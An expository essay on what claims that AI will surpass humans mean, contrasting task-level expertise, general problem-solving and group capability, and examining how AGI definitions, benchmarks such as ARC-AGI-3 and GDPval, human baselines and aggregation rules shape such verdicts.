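# What "AI will surpass humans" means: expert performance on tasks, general problem-solving and the capability of human groups

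## What people mean when they say AI will surpass humans

Researchers, company heads and forecasters often say that artificial intelligence (AI) has surpassed humans or soon will. Many of these statements use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI usually means an AI with broad ability at about the human level, and ASI means an AI far above that level in nearly every field. Writers differ over which humans set the level and which abilities count, so they may disagree about whether a particular system is AGI.

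People who test such claims often use four more terms. A *model* is the trained program itself, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, which learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which controls what information the model can retain and which tools it can use.

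### One forecast, three verdicts

At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that AI "smarter than any human" might exist by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. He said that by 2030 or 2031 AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively". Both remarks are in the World Economic Forum's published transcript.

Suppose three people who agree on all the facts hear the first remark. To keep the example simple, the facts are that the best model outscores specialists on most of the written tasks it has been given, that it needs far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, and that nobody has yet tested it against a working laboratory or firm.

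Anna thinks being smart means doing better work, so she says Musk was right. Ben thinks it means coping with new situations, so he says Musk was wrong. Chloe points out that a chemist can do little without journals, instruments and colleagues. She wants to compare the AI with the chemist's whole laboratory, and says nobody knows yet whether Musk was right. None of them has misread a test result, and another test of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

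Whether current AI systems count as AGI depends on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions that measure performance, but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or the efficiency of learning. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without data on how much human labour AI had replaced. A sixth position rejects the yes-or-no question altogether. The exact tally deserves little weight, because one person chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the demonstration, and AI has improved a good deal since. The spread of results is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different things.

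The wording of a forecast can also change over time. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported that in April 2024 Musk expected AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he expected AI to do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level" by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares the two forecasts and concludes that Musk essentially just pushed back the date. But the claim also changed, from being smarter than any one human at unspecified tasks to being superhuman at digital tasks, with no mention of which humans AI would surpass. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, is doubtful partly on the grounds that machines still make things up and that the smartest people can write prize-worthy novels. He is comparing AI with the best person at each thing, which is a much higher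 bar than any one human.

### The three readings

Anna takes the claim to mean *task-level superiority*, meaning that the AI does better than people, usually experts, on each or most of a stated set of tasks. Testers score each task separately, then count those on which the AI did better. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar test, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. OpenAI's charter, which refers to "economically valuable work", also fits this reading. Such claims are the easiest to check, but someone has to choose the tasks, and outperforming people on those tasks is weak evidence about anything else.

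Ben takes the phrase to mean *general problem-solving*, the ability to learn or work out solutions to a wide range of problems the AI was not prepared for. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, similarly define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". The relevant evidence is success on unfamiliar problems, since success on familiar ones may only reflect preparation. A bright twelve-year-old loses to a specialist at nearly every professional task but may still be good at general problem-solving, so a list of expert tasks is not an adequate test of it.

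Chloe's reading is *group-level capability*, meaning what people achieve together through specialisation, institutions, tools and inherited knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machines with humanity's combined intellectual capability as well as with individuals, and he treats firms, academic communities and whole countries as ways of increasing intelligence. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) doubt that anyone could measure the intelligence of all humanity. They also note that most benchmarks test a single model working alone, so there is less evidence on this reading than on the other two. Musk forecasts that AI will surpass all humans together about four years after it surpasses any individual human. Groups of every size, from a pair of co-authors upwards, fall between those two points, and a claim about one size may not hold for another.

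### What makes a claim well posed

A claim is *well posed* when its terms are defined precisely enough that informed people would agree on what observation would settle it, even if they disagree about what the observation will show. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which is precise because anyone can check it by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which may stay unclear even after the count.

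The choice of definition can have financial consequences. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, a milestone that affects Microsoft's rights to the technology, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. If Anna, Ben and Chloe were the panel, they could agree on every benchmark result and still disagree about whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

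A claim can fall short in three ways, and the repairs differ.

A claim is *ambiguous* if it has several meanings. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can clear up the confusion just by saying which they mean. "Smarter than humans" is ambiguous because it can have any of the three meanings above.

A *vague* claim has no sharp threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. The speaker can stipulate a cut-off, but others will judge it by how useful it is, since it cannot be true or false.

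An *incomplete* claim is missing a necessary part. "Tall" needs a comparison class, because a tall jockey may be a short basketball player, and "surpasses" needs somebody to surpass. Aguilera Briones finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Completing a claim does not remove its vagueness, because some jockeys are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, even compared with other jockeys.

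These faults are not entirely separate. Égré counts vagueness as a kind of ambiguity in which the candidate meanings are close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". The three readings of "smarter" are much further apart, so the same system can count as smarter than humans on one reading and not on another. It therefore makes sense to ask which meaning is intended before asking where the threshold is.

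People sometimes go from "there is no sharp line" to "the claim is empty", and this is a mistake. Égré models "tall" by letting the threshold vary around 180 cm in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a person of height $h$ counts as tall is then

$$P(\text{tall} \mid h) = \Phi\left(\frac{h - 180}{5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 180 cm the formula gives 50%, and at 185 cm about 84%. At 195 cm it gives more than 99.8%, and the argument over where "tall" begins no longer matters. Some philosophers put the same point without probabilities: a vague statement is true if it comes out true on every acceptable way of sharpening it. "Calculators are much faster than people at long division" passes, although nobody has ever defined "much".

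"Smarter" is harder to apply than "tall" because it has more than one dimension. As Égré points out, "intelligent" leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them. A case is therefore clear only if the verdict is the same under every reasonable weighting of the qualities and every reasonable threshold. An AI that beats everyone at mathematics but loses to most people at planning a week's work is smarter under some weightings and less smart under others. Whether such a system is smarter overall is the kind of question that the mathematician Émile Borel called "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". Whether it is better at mathematics, or at planning, may still have a clear answer.

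More testing could settle some doubtful cases but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes cases in which the question is clear but the means of answering it are incomplete from cases in which the question itself is incomplete. For example, two people might disagree about whether an AI surpasses humans at preparing tax returns. A test could settle this if they disagree only because nobody has run one, but not if one of them is comparing the AI with tax accountants and the other with taxpayers.

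### How "general" came to mean "superhuman"

In 1997, Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a little-noticed draft paper about the risk of future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could do work in industry or the military that would otherwise need a human mind.

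The term spread after it was coined a second time, independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond", provisionally titled "Real AI". He asked friends for a less provocative title, and Shane Legg suggested Artificial General Intelligence. The editors had considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, but its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed an insulting name for a program such as the chess computer Deep Blue. "Strong AI" also already had a separate meaning in philosophy. Goertzel had some reservations about "general" too, since every real system is better at some problems than at others. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

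The new term was meant to contrast with "narrow" AI, which did one thing. That contrast has faded. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how the idea of generality has lately merged with that of superhuman intelligence, and quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google as saying that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) observes that OpenAI's definition, too, is about outperforming humans and does not explicitly emphasise generality.

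Early users of the term "AGI" also expected superhuman ability, so its meaning has not simply shifted from "general" to "superhuman". Gubrud's original definition included "surpass", and Gubrud thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because machines do not tire and people can copy them without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. Goertzel's circle likewise expected AGI to lead to ASI. These early users mostly expected superhuman ability to follow from generality, whereas many later users have made it part of what "AGI" means.

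Machines' successes have also changed what people count as intelligence. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess mattered less in arguments about intelligence. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test by holding typed conversations that judges could not reliably tell from a person's, but the result got little news coverage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that each time a machine does something thought to require intelligence, people stop counting that ability as "real" intelligence. So people who disagree about whether AGI arrived years ago or is still to come may be using the word as it was used at different times.

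### Level and generality

The claim that AI will surpass humans can conflate two separate dimensions: level, which is how good a system is at what it does, and generality, which is how many different kinds of thing it can do. In Musser's examples, a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for everything else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because a user could ask for almost anything and get some sort of attempt. Making the calculator a million times faster would raise its level without making it more general.

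Evidence about one dimension therefore gives little support to a claim about the other. A record score at chess or protein design shows a high level of performance but not breadth, while a chatbot that attempts any task shows breadth but may not outperform people at any of them. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent, listeners needed to know whether its systems had improved in level or in breadth.

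People also disagree about what makes a system general. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here because language models could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word requires grammar and considerable knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the claim that those models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. The models of 2023 were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never explained why these abilities mattered less than translation or writing code. The objection seems right within its limits. Nobody can do everything, so calling any system general involves deciding which gaps are acceptable.

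### Contested concepts and values

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave a reason to doubt that a committee could ever settle the definition. He held that the proper use of some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, "inevitably involves endless disputes", and that these disputes are genuine, with respectable arguments on every side.

Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary game, something like skittles, in which teams compete to be "the champions" without points or judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters have reasons for believing that their team plays best. Five conditions define a concept of this kind. People use the word to praise an achievement, the achievement has several parts, and people can rank those parts differently without absurdity. What counts as achieving it may change unpredictably with circumstances.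 Each side also knows that others use the word differently, and maintains its own use against theirs.

Gallie saw that a term people are merely confused about could meet all five conditions, since the teams in his example might simply be playing different games. He therefore added two more. All sides must trace their use of the term to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

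Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several of the features on Gallie's list but leaves the exemplar undecided, and borrows only the prediction that more evidence about what AI can do will not end the argument. If everyone starts from the human mind, with Anna giving most weight to its expertise, Ben to its adaptability and Chloe to its talent for joint work, their dispute is of Gallie's kind and will continue. If they have entirely different things in mind, the word is ambiguous, and they could end the dispute by using three different words. Someone judging a particular claim does not need to settle this, because in both cases they have to find out which achievement the speaker means and judge that.

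Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a related view through a different argument. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines it takes a position on what is worth being good at. *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, is their best example because its stated aim, to provide a common language for comparing systems, sounds neutral. Yet it leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, whereas Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, proposed that a machine should have to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee.

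Claims about intelligence can still be tested. Health is a thick concept too, and doctors still measure blood pressure. But what to measure depends on what somebody wants to know. A list of tasks without physical work may suit an employer interested in office jobs, while a hospital planner who is short of nurses would need a different list.

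## Writing the claim out in full

Most claims that AI surpasses humans leave out something a tester would need to know. The first step in judging one is to rewrite it as a sentence with six blanks:

> System S does better than humans H on tasks T, under conditions C, by aggregation rule R, by date D.

An aggregation rule turns many scores into one verdict, for example by averaging them or counting the tasks won. In his Davos remark, Musk gave the date (the end of 2026) and partly specified the humans ("any human"), but he left the other four blanks for the listener to fill in.

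Here is a claim with every blank filled: by November 2026, the model Gemini 3.8 Flash was more accurate on average, across 960 two-choice questions about pictures, than adults from an online panel who read each question first and then looked at the picture for as long as they liked. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this result. People with quite different ideas of intelligence could agree on whether the claim is true.

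A claim can leave a detail unspecified if every reasonable way of specifying it gives the same answer, as with the claim that calculators surpass humans at long division. For most current claims about AI, though, the answer depends on the missing details.

### The system

"AI" can mean a bare model or a model inside a harness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a bare model's score is a poor guide to the product people use. They acknowledge that the same model then counts as more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

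That drawback seems acceptable for a claim about what AI can do in practice, provided the harness is named in the claim. It matters more for a claim about a particular ability, such as memory, because a model with a search engine can do well on a history test without remembering any history.

People also use "AI" for whichever program is best at each task. Stockfish plays chess and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. In *Position*, which introduced the Levels of AGI framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate both as superhuman within their narrow fields. But Stockfish can't predict a protein's shape. Someone who cites both as evidence that AI surpasses humans is comparing a collection of programs with people, and a fair comparison would also allow a different human expert for each task.

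### The humans

The options run from an ordinary adult to an organised group, and the right one depends on what somebody wants to decide.

For general ability, Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They want to cover the full range of human ability, but also to learn how AI will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain by adulthood and through schooling. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard, which is less exact and probably higher.

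Comparing an AI with ordinary adults sets too low a standard for skilled work. An AI that translates Hungarian badly would still outperform nearly everyone in a sample of American high-school graduates, because most of them know no Hungarian, but it would outperform almost nobody in a sample of Hungarian speakers. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. An employer deciding whether to use AI for translation needs that comparison, and might narrow it further to the translators who would otherwise get the job.

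Claims about discovery should compare AI with the best person in the world at the task, because a proof that a typical mathematician couldn't find may be routine for a few specialists. If the work normally takes an organisation, as building an aircraft does, the comparison has to be with an organisation.

### The tasks

"Most tasks" means little without a list of the tasks, because the share on which an AI beats humans depends on how the list divides them. If the list has two tasks, arithmetic and planning, an AI that is better than humans at arithmetic but worse at planning beats them on half. If the list instead counts addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately, the same AI beats them on four tasks out of five.

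Anyone making the claim should therefore explain how the tasks were chosen. Testers often prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and Morris and colleagues warn that these may miss skills people value. Burnell and colleagues want some tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and others at the limits of human ability. They also want testers to keep the questions private, because a system that has already seen the answers may score well without being able to solve similar problems.

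Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They suggest that a system falls short of a given level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do but it can't. This makes sense for a claim about generality, since developers could prepare a system for a fixed list. It works less well for a contract or a bet, because the parties would need to know in advance which tasks will count.

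### The conditions

Conditions include the time allowed, the tools, the number of attempts and the way the tester presents the task, and changing them can reverse a verdict. Kang and colleagues showed people pictures either for 80 milliseconds, which is long enough to get the gist of a scene, or for as long as they wanted. Some participants saw the question before the picture and others only afterwards. Online participants' accuracy rose from 66.9% when they had only a glimpse and saw the question afterwards to 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time.

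The researchers gave the same questions to 20 AI models and compared the same set of answers from each model with the results of two groups of people. Thirteen models did better than the people who had only a glimpse, but only six did better than the people who had the question first and all the time they wanted.

An 80-millisecond glimpse is an extreme condition that few people would choose for a fair contest. But a report might leave out whether the question or the picture came first, and that order changed accuracy by 5.2 percentage points among people with unlimited time.

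The number of attempts matters as well. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* objects to comparisons between AI and the students at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad because models often write several solutions, grade them and submit the best. The article likens this to several students working separately and then handing in the strongest answer. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, and the solver can always recognise a correct solution, the chance of success with $n$ independent attempts is

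$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$, one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 94% of the time. Eight equally good students could do just as well. An AI can be allowed eight attempts, but anyone making the claim then has to state this and specify whether the AI is being compared with one student or eight.

### The aggregation rule and the date

An average makes sense when a strong result on one task can make up for a weak result on another. The scores must also be on comparable scales, since 90 marks on an easy test may represent less ability than 50 on a hard one. Counting the tasks the AI wins avoids the problem of scales but treats narrow and large wins alike. If the AI has to do a whole job unaided and one bad step would ruin it, its lowest score may be the most relevant.

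A tester can also report the separate results without giving a single verdict. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile that shows the percentage of the human sample the AI outperforms on each of ten abilities. Readers can then apply their own rule for reaching an overall verdict, although the tester still has to combine the results of individual tasks within each ability.

The date in the claim could refer to when a system first works in a company's laboratory, when the company releases it, or when it does much of the world's work. Release may come months after the system first works, and widespread use may take years. Morris and colleagues would use the date on which a system demonstrates the ability, because law and social attitudes can delay its use for reasons unrelated to what it can do.

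People's abilities also change over time. A forecast that AI will outperform accountants by 2030 could refer to accountants as they work today, or to accountants in 2030 with whatever AI tools they have by then. AI could outperform the first group without ever outperforming the second.

### The comparators in symbols

The choice of humans and the choice of aggregation rule affect each other, which is easier to see with some notation. Let $s(x,t)$ be the score of $x$ on task $t$, where $x$ can be a person, a group or the AI ($A$).

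The AI beats the median person on a task if

$$s(A,t) > \operatorname{median}_p\, s(p,t)$$

It beats one named person $p$ across the whole list if

$$s(A,t) > s(p,t) \quad \text{for every task } t$$

or, under a gentler rule, if its average is higher than that person's. It beats the best person at each task if

$$s(A,t) > \max_p\, s(p,t) \quad \text{for every task } t$$

where the best person may be somebody different each time. And it beats an organised group $G$ on a task if

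$$s(A,t) > s(G,t)$$

where $s(G,t)$ is the score for what the group produces together.

Now take three people, Dara, Emil and Fay, and three tasks.

| | Drafting a contract | Analysing a sample | Writing a program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 90 | 40 | 30 | 53.3 |
| Emil | 40 | 90 | 30 | 53.3 |
| Fay | 30 | 40 | 90 | 53.3 |
| The AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The AI has a higher average than any of the three people and beats each of them on two of the three tasks. But if Dara drafts the contract, Emil analyses the sample and Fay writes the program, each scores 90 and the AI loses all three. It is therefore fair to say that the AI is better than any one of them, and also that it is worse than some person at every task in the table.

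The gap between the best all-rounder and the best person at each task follows from a general inequality. For $n$ tasks,

$$\max_p \frac{1}{n}\sum_t s(p,t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \max_p s(p,t)$$

The left side is the average score of the best all-rounder, and the right side is the average from using the best person for each task. Nobody can outscore the best person at a task, so the left side can't exceed the right. The two are equal only if one person is best, or joint best, at everything. Here the left side is 53.3 and the right side is 90. No single person is best at everything on a long list of skilled tasks, so no individual meets the best-at-each-task standard. An AI that falls short of that standard may therefore still be more capable than any individual.

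If the rule requires the AI to beat every person on every task, "better than any human" and "better than the best human at each task" mean the same thing. They differ only when the rule lets a strong result on one task make up for a weak one on another. Someone who says "better than any human" without giving a rule could therefore mean an average just over 53.3 or a score above 90 on every task.

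The median can mislead in the opposite direction. The median scores on the three tasks are 40, 40 and 30, which average 36.7, well below each person's own average. An AI that scored 45 on every task would beat the median human on all three and still have a lower average than Dara, Emil or Fay. This is because each of them is good at one task and poor at the others, so the median score on each task comes from someone working outside their speciality.

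The group's score of 90 depends on each person taking the task they do best. A real group may do worse because its members misjudge who is good at what or lose time coordinating. It may also do better because they check each other's work or do something none of them could do alone. Testers therefore have to measure $s(G,t)$ directly rather than calculate it from the members' separate scores.

### Percentile levels and "full" AGI

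The Levels of AGI framework uses percentiles to say which humans a system has to beat. Above Level 0, which means no AI, there are five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
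| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some things and still below the median at others. ASI is a general system at Level 5. Morris and colleagues hesitate to specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Without a fixed share, two testers could agree on every score and still assign different levels.

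The group of skilled adults changes with the task. To be Competent at translating Hungarian, a system has to match the median person who can translate Hungarian, and for drafting wills, the median person who can draft one. Few people could do both. If a system is tested on a list of hundreds of specialised skills, no individual comes close to being Competent at most of them, even though Competent is only the second of the five levels. Plenty of people would qualify if the tasks were mostly things that every adult does. Readers can't tell from the level's name which kind of list the tester used.

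Level 5 is also difficult to verify, because nobody can test all humans. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI to match the highest score in their human sample, but noted that it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum. The strongest profile they describe is the 99th percentile on all ten abilities, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from that.

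The physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI by a standard that he says no individual human meets. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he describes it as AI that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, acquire new skills and apply its abilities in new fields. He says this is the intelligence that "large collections of top human experts would have if combined", and asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of as a single person.

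Aguirre's picture of ten experts wrapped into one is closer to the best person at each task than to an organised group, because ten experts in a laboratory have to explain things to each other and sometimes fail. Somebody who uses this definition can say that AGI has not arrived without denying that AI may already be more capable than any one person.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, humans can solve 100% of the games and leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, but the two percentages measure different things.

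The human figure comes from tests in San Francisco, where members of the public played games in 90-minute sessions. They received $115–140 per session and another $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, without having seen it before. A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level, and the developers revised or dropped games that were too hard.

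So the 100% was guaranteed in advance, because however good or bad the players were, a game stayed in the set only if at least two people had beaten it. No single person achieved that score. The report counts 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, or about six attempts each, so nobody came near to playing all 135 games. In the notation above, "humans" means the second-best of about ten people at each game, and that person changes from game to game.

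The rule can also admit games that most people can't solve. If one person in ten is able to solve a game, the chance that at least two out of ten testers will solve it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10(0.1)(0.9^{9}) \approx 26\%$$

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. Its table adds up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 attempts but only 15 successes. If every game counts equally, the average success rate is 45%. All ten players who tried the easiest game solved it, while only two of 14 solved the hardest. Only six of the 25 games had success rates above 50%.

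"Humans solve 42%" needs qualifying just as "humans solve 100%" does. Players had a limited session and were paid for each game they solved, so they could sometimes earn more by abandoning a difficult game and trying another. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players could usually continue for 20, and some of those who gave up might have succeeded with more patience. On the other hand, the testers excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, and the public games are deliberately easier than the private ones used to score AI, so human success rates on the private games may well be lower.

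The AI percentage measures efficiency. For each level that an AI completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of moves by the AI's number and squares the result, so an AI that needs twice as many moves gets 25%. A person who needed twice as many moves would still count as having solved the game. The AI scores also reflect failures to complete levels, because ARC Prize stops a system after five times the baseline number of moves, and a system that completed every level within that limit would score at least 4%. But a like-for-like comparison would either count the games that AI completes on its first attempt or apply the efficiency formula to every human attempt, including failed ones.

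The baseline has also changed, from the second-best player on each level to the median player. ARC Prize made this change because it found that an early choice, made before a player could know the best route, sometimes decided how few moves were possible, so one lucky run could set the standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer rule out a perfect total. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both humans and AI, which matters much more for scores below 1% than for scores near 100%.

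This "median player" is the median among the people who finished the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies the third-best player when four or five people finish. By the same rule, the median player is the second-best when only two or three finish. Only two or three people finished the final level in five of the 25 public games, and the final level carries the most weight in a game's score. When most people never complete a level, the median person has no move count to compare with the AI's.

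### Common faults

Even in careful writing, a claim often starts by comparing AI with one group of humans and ends by comparing it with another. Aguirre describes "human-competitive" AI in the text as performing a broad range of tasks at the level of a typical professional, but writes "average human level" in the table on the same page. The average human isn't a professional in most fields, so an AI could meet one version of the definition years before the other. Writers can avoid this problem by specifying which humans they mean each time the comparison appears and checking that the group hasn't changed.

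Another fault is testing people without their usual tools. Published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark that involves finding small details in large images, is about 99%. The participants in Kang and colleagues' experiment scored 60.6% on a sample of V\* questions, even when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. The two tests used different formats, but the participants also could not zoom in, and the researchers suspect that some details were too small to see. A model that beats people under those conditions might not beat somebody with an ordinary image viewer.

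Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI the same tools. Morris and colleagues think the choice of tools may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace. The two policies can conflict, since the tools a lawyer normally uses may be useless to a language model. For a claim about practical work, letting people use their usual tools seems better. But those tools increasingly include AI, and the comparison is then between AI alone and a person with AI.

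Many comparisons have no adequate human sample. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human result, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people produced it. Sample size matters most for claims that an AI beats everyone. If an AI outscores all ten people in a random sample, as many as 26% of the population could still be better than it, at the usual 95% confidence. To bring that figure below 1%, the AI would have to outscore everyone in a random sample of about 300 people.

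Testers may also leave out the people who failed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It bases the human time for a task on successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's figures are more reliable for judging how fast AI is improving than for judging exactly which people it has overtaken.

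*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers should state the number of human participants, how they recruited them and how the human test differed from the AI's. The standard should also cover pay, because an unpaid volunteer has little reason to spend twenty minutes on a frustrating puzzle and may give up on problems that the same person would solve at work.

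## Testing whether AI beats experts task by task

The claim that AI beats experts at specific tasks is the easiest of the three to test, because people already do those tasks and judge each other's work. Several well-known definitions of AGI are based on performance at tasks or jobs, but they set very different standards.

### Definitions that count tasks or jobs

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, or how to measure a share of work. It also requires autonomy, so a system that does excellent work only when an expert sets up every step would not qualify. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), new principles from OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, put less weight on AGI. Definitions like the charter's are still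 used, though, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review of forecasts at the research organisation RAND.

In a 2005 paper quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that counts the jobs machines can do acceptably. He said machines need only be capable of taking over the jobs, whether or not anyone lets them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the research institute MIRI, suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a list, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI thinks this is a little unfair to machines, since probably no single person could pass every exam, but adds that many unusually able people could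 pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each.

Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Katja Grace and colleagues, who run the best-known series for the research group AI Impacts, define it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

A machine that did every job exactly as well as the people now doing it would pass Nilsson's test in full, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people. A machine that outperformed people at 60% of all work could meet OpenAI's definition and still fall far short of HLMI.

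### From real work to a win rate

A fair test starts from a list of work that people actually do, such as O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The tester draws tasks from the list by a rule fixed in advance, and professionals in each field do them. Other professionals then compare the AI's work with the human's, without knowing which is which, and record a win, a tie or a loss for the AI. The overall win rate is

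$$W = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, x_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the AI wins task $t$ and 0 if it loses, and $w_t$ is the weight of the task.

How ties are counted also matters, because an AI can win or tie more than half of its comparisons with human professionals without being ahead of them. Suppose the AI wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40. The AI and the professionals then both have a "wins or ties" rate of 60%.

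How a test weights tasks can matter more than how it counts ties. Suppose a small law office does three kinds of work each month, and the AI does better than the staff at two of them.

| Work | Tasks | Hours per task | Total hours | Wage per hour | Total wages | Who does it better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | $40 | $1,200 | AI |
| Contract analysis | 10 | 4 | 40 | $150 | $6,000 | AI |
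| Collecting evidence from clients | 30 | 4 | 120 | $40 | $4,800 | Staff |
| Total | 100 | | 190 | | $12,000 | |

The AI does better on 70% of the tasks, which take up 37% of the hours and earn 60% of the wages. So it outperforms the staff at "most" of their work when measured by number of tasks or by wages, but not by hours. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable" suggests weighting by wages, while someone planning how many people to employ would care more about hours.

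### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own test of this kind, covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital. The 44 occupations include compliance officers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a finished piece of work to compare the AI's against. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor.

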